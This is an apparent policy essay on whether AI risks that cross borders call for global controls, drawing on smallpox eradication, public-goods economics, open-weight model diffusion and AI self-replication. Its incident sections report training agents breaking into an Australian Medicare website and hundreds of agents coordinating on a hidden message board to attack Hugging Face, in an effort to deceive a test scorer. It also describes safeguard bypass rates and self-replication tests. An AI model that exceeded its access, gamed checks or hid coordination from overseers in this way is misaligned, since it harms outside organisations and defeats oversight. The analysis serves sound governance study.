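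The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population. In eastern Nigeria, William Foege and his colleagues had too little vaccine for that, so they searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission stopped even though much of the population was unvaccinated. Health workers adopted the method elsewhere, including in India, where they went from house to house looking for patients. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

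Every country had to eliminate smallpox, since a single surviving chain of infection could have spread the disease again. This made eradication a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, or in this case the least able. The campaign dealt with this mostly by helping the countries that needed it. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and foreign donors paid roughly a third of the campaign's cost of about $300 million. Countries already free of smallpox had a selfish reason to contribute, because eradication let them stop vaccinating their own people. No treaty set penalties for countries that failed, so smallpox supports the case for worldwide action more clearly than the case for binding worldwide rules.

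Smallpox was easier to eradicate than most diseases. The virus had no animal host, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. COVID-19 spreads from people without symptoms, infects animals and can infect the same person repeatedly. An eradication campaign like the one against smallpox would probably fail against it, however well countries cooperated.

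### What a delay is worth

Smallpox campaigners had a vaccine from the start, but a country facing a new disease may have to wait for one. Bajardi and colleagues note that two weeks is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine but long enough to improve surveillance and move supplies to where hospitals will need them.

Even a short delay makes domestic measures more effective. Early in an epidemic, a country that has kept out 90% of infected travelers has about a tenth as many cases on any given day as it would have had otherwise. Contact tracers can cope with an outbreak that would overwhelm them at ten times the size. In the model of New Zealand's first outbreak, starting the strictest lockdown five days earlier would have prevented about 500 cases, a third of the total, and ten deaths.

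New Zealand's much longer delay gave it time to vaccinate. It began mass vaccination in February 2021, and when Omicron spread widely a year later the population was highly vaccinated, as MRINZ's *Long-term mortality study highlights effectiveness of New Zealand COVID-19 public health measures* notes. This counts against the premise that a country can't keep a pathogen out or limit the damage to a tolerable level by its own efforts. The virus eventually got in, but New Zealand largely kept the damage tolerable. However, it relied on foreign companies to develop and make the vaccine. If nobody abroad had produced one, the country would have had to choose between keeping its border closed indefinitely and letting the virus reach people with no immunity.

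## When does harm that crosses borders require rules that cross them too?

Governments need a common rule against a harm when each, acting alone, would do too little to prevent it. Economists generally expect this when the harm is a cross-border externality, a cost that activity in one country imposes on people in another who have no say in it. Suppose a safety law would cost a country $10 million a year and prevent $30 million of damage, only $6 million of it at home. The world would be $20 million better off, but a government that counts only its own citizens' losses would reject the law because they would be $4 million worse off. The Philippine Congress was in roughly this position before the ILOVEYOU worm, which hurt richer countries most.

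A state can tax, fine or regulate people within its borders who harm others. No institution has the same power over states, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). States join treaties voluntarily, so a treaty has to give them reasons of their own to join and obey. Each state is also tempted to free-ride, letting others provide protection that it will enjoy anyway.

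This explains why a state neglects the harm it sends abroad, but not how many states have to agree on a remedy. Pollution in the Great Lakes crosses a border, but Canada and the United States can deal with it between themselves. The number of states needed depends partly on how their efforts combine.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate efforts can produce a shared benefit. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states, and X is the protection they all get.

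| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Inventing a vaccine |

Barrett built *Why Cooperate?* (2007), his book on global problems, around the same three categories. A best-shot problem may need no agreement. Barrett estimates that polio vaccines were worth more to the United States alone than they cost to develop, and other countries could then use them. Marcus Hutchins also provided a best shot when he registered WannaCry's domain. Best shots fail when everyone waits for someone else to act, or when nobody has enough to gain. Vaccines for tropical diseases have suffered from the second problem, since rich countries would benefit little from them.

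In a sum problem, cutting a ton of emissions has the same effect in any country, so an agreement among the largest emitters can achieve most of the reduction needed. Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's book that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter.

Hirshleifer found that people acting voluntarily come closer to the right level of effort when protection depends on the least careful participant (the weakest-link rule) than when it depends on everyone's combined effort (the sum rule). They fall furthest short when it depends on the single best effort (the best-shot rule). Under the weakest-link rule, a participant who does less than the others lowers its own protection too, so it gains nothing by free-riding. The case for binding every state may therefore be weaker than it looks for weakest-link problems, even though one careless country can undo everyone else's work.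 *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports that laboratory experiments strongly confirmed the pattern.

In a weakest-link problem, success requires every state to do its part. States may do so without being forced, provided they value the result and can afford it. The difficulty is with states that don't or can't, which is why the smallpox campaign spent so much effort helping poor countries. Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right tool for such problems, since any state can decline to join.

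He puts defense against bioterrorism in the weakest-link category, because a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing attacks, since most of the benefit goes to foreigners and other governments may be careless anyway. They will prefer to spend on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

Bioterrorism fits the weakest-link formula exactly only if attackers seek out the laxest country. If they stay where they are, a country's precautions still reduce the total danger even when another country takes none. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, allowed for such mixed cases with a formula that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and weights each one, so that the smallest can count most while the others still count.

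### How many states could cause the harm?

Suppose that each of 190 states independently has a 0.1% chance each year of letting someone start a catastrophe. The chance that all of them get through the year safely is 0.999¹⁹⁰, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%. If only five states have the capability, the chance is about 0.5%.

If each of N capable states has a probability P of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in y years is 1 − (1 − P)^(Ny). *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long civilization would survive if many people could each end it.

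| Capable states | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 190 | 17% | 85% |

The 0.1% is an invented figure, but the comparison helps in choosing between national control, a small-group agreement and global control. If one of the 190 states eliminated its own risk entirely, the world's yearly risk would fall only from 17.3% to 17.2%, so its citizens would gain almost nothing from their own law. If one of the five did the same, the risk would fall by a fifth, and an agreement among all five could remove it. Whether a small-group agreement is enough therefore depends on the number of capable actors, which for AI depends on how far the capability spreads.

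States are unlikely to be equally dangerous. If five states had a 2% yearly risk each and the other 185 had 0.01% each, the total yearly risk would be about 11%. An agreement that made the five safe would cut it to less than 2%. Even when all 190 are equally dangerous, a rule can be useful without covering every state, because small independent risks roughly add up. If the rule worked perfectly in 185 states and the other five carried on as before, the yearly risk would be 0.5%.

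The risks in different countries may not be independent, however. If people everywhere use the same AI model, a flaw in its safeguards raises the risk in every country at once. The developer's home country could then lower the risk in all 190 countries by requiring the developer to fix the flaw.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a contest between AI developers under two alternative assumptions. In one, each competitor has its own chance of causing a disaster, as in the example of the 190 states. In the other, only the winner can cause one, so if every possible winner carries a 0.1% risk, the total risk is 0.1% however many compete. This second assumption may suit fears about whoever first builds an overwhelmingly powerful system, but it suits the misuse version of the argument poorly. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs only a good enough model, and people in many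 countries could have one at the same time.

### Regulatory arbitrage

These calculations also assume that a rule in one country leaves the risk elsewhere unchanged. The rule could increase that risk if people move the activity to a country with laxer rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. If 185 states adopted a strict rule and everyone planning an attack moved to the other five, the rule would prevent none of the attacks.

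*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of a burglar who picks one of n identical houses at random, so each has a 1/n chance of a break-in. When one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar chooses among the rest, and the chance for each of them rises to 1/(n − 1). The alarm helps its owner but prevents no burglaries. Whether attackers who use AI would switch targets as easily is an empirical question.

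AI companies argue against national rules by pointing to the prospect of arbitrage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper replies that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment. Because the Chinese rules also cover content, they are weak evidence that China restricts dangerous capabilities, but they do count against the idea that every government will relax its rules to gain an edge.

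Even under a shared law, developers may still seek out the most lenient country, because countries can apply the same text differently. The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers may choose whichever national sandbox seems least strict.

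A large market can also limit regulatory arbitrage without a global agreement. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output, and its drafters said they wanted to prevent circumvention. A company that wants European customers therefore gains less by moving away. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) identifies a possible loophole, which is that if a human makes the final decision, a company might argue that the output used in Europe did not come from an AI system.

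*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls unanimity unrealistic and argues that the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction could deter much of the regulatory arbitrage by aligning their basic rules. That is plausible for companies because they need customers in large markets, but this incentive doesn't apply to someone in a fourth country using AI to make a pathogen. The three jurisdictions could still make the task harder by regulating the companies whose models that person uses.

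### Interdependent security

One party's carelessness can also reduce the value of another's precautions. Kunreuther and Heal call this interdependent security, and their main example is airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. In a later paper also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) describe the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. By their account, terrorists checked the bag containing the bomb in Malta with an airline that had minimal security, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

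Suppose two airlines must each decide whether to screen bags. In Kunreuther and Heal's illustrative figures, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of an explosion from its own passengers' bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, that adds a 20% chance of an explosion from a transferred bag. An explosion costs 1,000, and screening costs 95.

If the partner screens, an airline that also screens avoids an expected loss of 100, so the 95 is worth paying. If the partner doesn't, there is a one-in-five chance that a transferred bomb will destroy the plane anyway, making the airline's own screening useless. Screening is then worth only 80, so the airline does better not to pay for it. If p is the 10%, q the 20% and L the loss, screening is worth pL when the partner screens and pL(1 − q) when it doesn't. The two stable outcomes are that both airlines screen, at a cost of 95 each, or that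 neither does and each faces an expected loss of 280.

On a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others, so carelessness does more damage. With the same figures and ten computers, protecting one is worth 100 if the other nine are protected, but only about 13 if none of them are. NotPetya spread in much this way, from infected machines to patched ones on the same network.

The effect disappears if a party can protect itself completely. The Israeli airline El Al screened transferred bags as well as its own, so it did not have to rely on other airlines' screening. New Zealand's border quarantine gave it similar but less complete protection. Countries with such strong defenses depend less on others' precautions, so the case for a common rule is weaker.

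When universal precaution and universal neglect are both stable outcomes, a few participants can sometimes shift all the rest. Heal and Kunreuther call such a group a critical coalition. Once its members invest in security, everyone else finds it worthwhile to do the same. If an agreement among a small group had this effect on AI, it would achieve nearly global compliance without a global treaty. The mechanism fails when other people's precautions make one's own less necessary, as with vaccination, where a person surrounded by vaccinated neighbors has less reason to get the shot.

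### Wanting to comply and gaining by cheating

Whether an agreement needs enforcement depends on what each state would do if it expected the others to comply. In the airline example, changing only the cost of screening can change whether enforcement is needed. Each cell shows the airline's total expected cost with screening, then without it.

| Cost of screening | Partner screens | Partner doesn't screen | Result |
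|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 / 100 | 270 / 280 | Both screen without any agreement |
| 95 | 95 / 100 | 295 / 280 | Each wants to do what the other does |
| 150 | 150 / 100 | 350 / 280 | Neither screens, though both would gain if both did |

When screening costs 95, each airline will screen if it has a believable assurance that the other will too. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt or trust dilemma. When screening costs 150, each airline does better by not screening, even if the other keeps its promise. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement will fail unless someone can reward compliance or punish cheating.

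Two states can often punish each other's violations without outside help. If Canada stopped controlling its pollution of the Great Lakes, the United States could credibly threaten to do the same. Barrett (1998) argues in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that such threats become less believable as more states join, because the states that carry them out lose more of the benefits of cooperation. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead without it. The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. According to Barrett, three are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others.

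The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded with nearly every country as a member. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid developing countries for the extra costs of complying. Bengio's proposed commercial barriers against countries without adequate AI rules resemble the trade restrictions, and his offer of shared benefits resembles the payments. Anomaly thinks Barrett's explanation of Montreal's success overlooks the fact that cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas replacing fossil fuels was expensive. Montreal's penalties and payments may have worked partly because complying cost so little.

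Researchers disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that slows down for safety always loses. The formula leaves out disasters that would hurt both states, because the paper assumes that governments care more about falling behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that both states would prefer mutual restraint. The race would then be a trust dilemma, in which each state would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need ways to check on each other.

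The answer may also depend on the rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This distinction supports the misuse version of the argument. A government that makes developers block requests for help with pathogens gives up little and protects its own people, so it may comply willingly. A state would give up much more by accepting a limit on how capable models can become, and it could gain a large advantage by secretly breaking that limit. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) explains that cooperation can last even then if states deal with each other repeatedly, care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating.

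### What researchers conclude about AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, chaired by Bengio, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It lists four problems that countries will find harder to solve without strong coordination: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity to govern, and incompatible national standards. It does not rule out partial success by countries acting alone.

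These problems call for different remedies, and externalities and arbitrage give the strongest grounds for binding rules. Incompatible standards are a coordination problem, like choosing a common language for pilots and air traffic controllers, and nobody gains much by cheating. States that lack the staff or expertise to regulate AI need help more than they need obligations. Help has limits, though, because a jurisdiction with no frontier developer can't regulate frontier models while they are being developed, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. It can still influence how companies deploy their models there.

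Bengio and colleagues also list the drawbacks of coordination. It constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules, can require long negotiations between countries with different values, and leaves governments less room to adapt rules to their own circumstances. Delay is a particular problem for AI. The report says the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years, and a treaty among 190 states could easily take even longer.

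Global rules could limit countries' freedom to experiment. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization advised against border restrictions. If that advice had been a binding global rule, New Zealand would have had to break it to close its border, and researchers would have found it harder to learn what worked by comparing countries. The same could happen with AI if governments agreed on a mistaken safety standard while evidence was still scarce.

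The review makes no policy recommendations and leaves open whether the world needs international coordination, where, and in what form. This is more cautious than Bengio's "of course" to the Senate, although the review does not necessarily represent his personal views. It also includes figures that favor a small-group agreement. Of the AI models that the research organization Epoch AI considered notable in 2024, the United States produced about 65% and China 24%, but these figures don't measure who could misuse the models.

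Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons why AI is becoming a subject for global rules. AI creates externalities that cross national borders, and the companies that develop it operate in many countries. They add that states with lighter regulation might gain a competitive edge, which could start a race to the bottom, so a level playing field could be in everyone's interest. Their example is autonomous weapons, but a level playing field there may not suit every state. They cite China's plan to use AI as a "leapfrog technology" to become more competitive, and a state that hopes to overtake its rivals may not want to stop competing.

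Multinational developers are a weaker reason for global rules, since the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies. Tallberg and colleagues also compare regional and global rules, and expect demands for global rules to persist because the harms and the main developers are spread across several regions. Two or three powerful jurisdictions in different regions could still agree on rules among themselves.

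### When the step holds

The step from cross-border harm to global control is sound if all five of these conditions hold:

1. Countries cannot block the harm or keep the damage tolerable by themselves. If they can, stronger defenses at home may be enough.
2. The states where the harm starts would do too little about it on their own, because foreigners bear much of the cost or because careful states would lose business or power.
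3. The danger comes from many states, or would move to states outside a smaller agreement. If a few states control most of it and it stays there, those few can make the rule.
4. A global rule would change what the dangerous states do. They must want to comply once others do, or other states must be able to detect cheating and make it unprofitable. States that are willing but unable to comply need money and expertise.
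5. The reduction in harm outweighs what countries lose in speed, flexibility and the chance to learn from different policies.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries can coordinate while keeping different national rules, provided the coordination deals with the gaps created by cross-border development and use. Two countries could therefore regulate AI companies quite differently and still both require safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen.

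## Do AI models and agents spread across borders as viruses do?

AI capabilities cross borders quickly, but so far people and companies have done nearly all the copying, whereas a computer worm copies itself. This difference matters if the case for global controls rests on AI spreading itself, because a state can regulate a company that publishes or hosts a model, and relatively few states are home to such companies. Capabilities can reach another country through five main channels.

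| Channel | Who does the copying | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | State best placed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use of a model hosted abroad | Nobody; only questions and answers cross the border | Seconds | Yes, the host can ban a user or withdraw the model | The host's |
| Download of an open-weight model | Anyone who wants a copy | Hours | No | The developer's, before release |
| Theft of a closed model's weights | An intruder or insider | Hours, once inside | No | The developer's, by requiring better security |
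| Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs | A rival developer, imperfectly | Probably weeks or months | Hardly; the stronger model's developer can block accounts but can't recall its answers | The state of either developer |
| An AI agent acting on foreign computers | Usually nobody; the model stays on its host's servers | Minutes or hours | The host can stop the agent but can't undo the damage | The host's |

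### Renting, downloading and stealing models

Most people who use a foreign model never have a copy of it. They send questions to a company's servers, and the company can refuse to answer. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports a rapid shift in this kind of use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many different models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of it in the Global South. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so its figures may be a poor guide to use by the general public.

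Yang argues that AI risk resembles a pathogen because most of it isn't held in known places under a chain of command, as nuclear arsenals are. The traffic figures only partly support this. When a user sends a question to a server in another country, the model stays in a known building that belongs to a known company. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so if one host bans a user, that user can switch to another host or run the model privately.

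Open models, which anyone can download, are harder to control than closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's servers. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases a model openly gives up these options permanently.

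Downloading an AI model takes longer than copying a computer virus, but a government would still not have time to react. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte to one byte per parameter, downloading a copy would take three to six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

A developer's government can act before a model is released, and developers can also hold a model back themselves. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given that reason, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests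 and trained the model to refuse malicious ones.

In Anthropic's tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple methods got past these protections between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which sells no models, similarly found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two earlier Chinese open-weight models.

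The United States has left this channel mostly open. It debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The government's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A ban would have stopped only American releases, and the most capable open models are Chinese.

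Theft can turn a closed model into something like an open one. In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. The weights of a current frontier model would be worth far more to a thief. The country where a company stores its weights can require strong security, but after a theft it depends on help from the country the thief is in, much as American prosecutors did after ILOVEYOU and NotPetya.

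### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, but making it can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing.

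American firms could slow Chinese developers by checking customers more carefully if distillation explains most of those developers' progress, but such checks would achieve little if they would have made most of it anyway. Distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it by contract in their terms of use, but they may find it hard to enforce those terms against a firm in China that used a false name or bought access through an intermediary.

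### How long can a national limit hold?

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones gives a rough estimate of how long one country could keep a capability out of general circulation. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

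Other estimates are of the same order.

| Source | When | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
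| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |

The research organization Epoch AI lists its estimates, including the four-month average since January 2026, in *Open-weight models*. The latest cyber figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These numbers don't show a clear trend. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow, but it based the latest figure on two models and warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

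The true gap may also be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, the gap would be seven or eight months.

Suppose the United States stopped its companies from offering the public some dangerous capability. On these figures, anyone could download a foreign model with the same capability within about three to seven months of the American model's expected release, or perhaps a year or so if the tests are misleading. The limit might hold for longer, because companies have their best models before they release them and foreign developers can't distill a model they can't use.

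One fairly close test of this began in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 was also very good at building attacks on software and was available to anyone. The limit on Mythos Preview was Anthropic's own decision, but a law that bound only American developers would probably not have kept this ability restricted for longer.

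The five months were still useful. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. English hospitals had two months to install a repair before WannaCry and failed to do so. The value of limiting a model, like that of closing a border against a disease, depends on what people do with the delay.

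Raschka's figures also suggest how much a wider agreement would add. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and American ones carried on, the gap would grow from about three months to about six. If both stopped, it would last until a developer somewhere else caught up. Such an agreement would need to include every country with developers who can train a model near the frontier, which is far fewer than 190 countries. If even one of them stayed out and its developers published their weights, people in all the others would have the model too.

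### The Medicare breach

An agent can cause harm in another country while the model that runs it stays in its own country. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was training broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

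The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept any access. But the agent read parts of the site's internal files and left a small test file on the server. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

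The delay worried Australians more. OpenAI had a record of the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. It did not tell the government until September 10, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed a warning to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, first saw the email almost 36 hours later and took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only nine days after the email.

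Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the UN General Assembly on September 23. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for the access and for the company's handling of it, and promised to help work out how developers and governments should report such incidents. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese called the company constructive after the breach became public. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee in October. The government now plans an AI safety law for 2027.

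An Australian law could require foreign companies to report such breaches quickly and could penalize violators that do business there. Australia would have had much more difficulty supervising a training run inside an American company. The United States could have done that by requiring developers to isolate agents in training and to warn foreign victims promptly. Australia could also have fixed the flaw in its own website, and it was responsible for nine of the days lost.

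### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, three weeks after the Medicare breach, agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a much larger attack. Although nobody had told them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and data for developers.

The trouble began in May, when agents in training found ways to leave each other messages through a shared internal service and to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of the company's teams saw some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the company's security tests.

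In these tests an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. By July 8 agents that were stuck had set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by July 13 the board had roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

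From July 11 the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and some private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

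The Decoder describes the aim of the agents' attack on another company as stealing test answers. According to METR, however, many agents already had the right codes but acted on the assumption that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have got the higher score without the attack.

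Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time it disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on July 19, after agents had started to break into more of its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. It quarantined the weights of the main model involved and delayed some of its training. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face had meanwhile used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself. A ban on open models would have taken away that tool.

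METR's findings have limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR took no payment from the company and stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's own report agrees on the main events.

Information and a plan spread among the agents in this incident. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message, and OpenAI found that agents picked up goals from one another. But OpenAI had started every agent that joined, so the spread was limited to the number of agents the company was running. Activity dropped sharply on July 12 and 13, when many of the runs ended.

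Both incidents began inside one American company, so the United States was the country best placed to prevent them. That may not be true of later incidents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. When they do, anyone with enough computing power, in any country, could run similar agents without safeguards, and no single government could order everyone running them to stop.

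### Could a model spread by itself?

An AI model would spread as a disease does only if it started new copies of itself faster than people shut the old ones down. Suppose each running copy sets up c working copies a day on other people's computers and survives for L days. Its reproduction number is then R = c × L. If each copy makes one new copy every ten days and people shut it down after five, R is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. If people take 20 days to shut it down, R is 2 and the number of copies keeps growing.

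Hardware keeps c low for the largest models. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take 18 to 35 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each, at the same half a byte to one byte per parameter. WannaCry, by contrast, was a few megabytes and ran on ordinary office computers. Few organizations own enough advanced chips to run such a large model, and most of those would notice a stranger using them or a rise in their power bills. The chips are a chokepoint, a scarce input that lets governments control an activity, and the United States already restricts their export.

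This protection is weaker for smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. A model that hijacked home computers would therefore be behind the frontier, but it could be as capable as the models that worried governments a year earlier.

L depends on how quickly people notice. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the agents that returned to its internal message board on July 8, and as many as 54 days to find the Medicare breach. These agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, where it had full records of what they did. If a copy ran on rented or stolen computers, its developer would have no such records, and the local authorities might be slow or unwilling to help.

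Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) broke self-replication into 86 tasks, covering getting money and computing power, copying out a model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running. It found that none of the five models tested posed a credible threat. The best one succeeded at many of the steps but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

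These were controlled tests in which nobody was trying to stop the model, so 60% overstates how often an escape would succeed in practice. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to do some of the same things against a real company's defenses. Bengio and colleagues also note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

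A self-spreading AI is therefore possible in principle and perhaps not far off, but neither of the 2026 incidents involved one. Such an AI would support the argument for global control better than any other channel, because a country that let copies run would endanger the rest, as a country with smallpox once did.

For now, open-weight models are the closest match to a virus. Once they are published, nobody can recall them, users can alter them, and borders do not contain them. Closing a border early can delay a disease by weeks, but published weights become available in every country on the same day. A government that blocked the download at home would gain little, because an attacker abroad would still have the model. Open-weight models are easier to control than a disease in one respect. An epidemic can start anywhere, but only a few developers can train a model near the frontier, so any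 rule has to apply to those developers before they publish.

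## Does AI make it easier to start a cyberattack or an epidemic from anywhere?

AI already helps people with modest skills carry out serious cyberattacks, but there is much less evidence that it can help an untrained person make a pathogen. The first premise of the misuse argument is that AI helps people make both computer viruses and pathogens that they couldn't make otherwise.

Researchers call the extra ability that someone gets from AI "uplift", and who gets it matters to the case for global controls. If AI only makes experts faster, attacks will mostly keep coming from the places where experts already work. If it also enables beginners to carry out attacks, a serious one could start in almost any country, and an agreement among only a few countries might leave out many of the places where people could misuse AI.

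### What Mythos Preview changed

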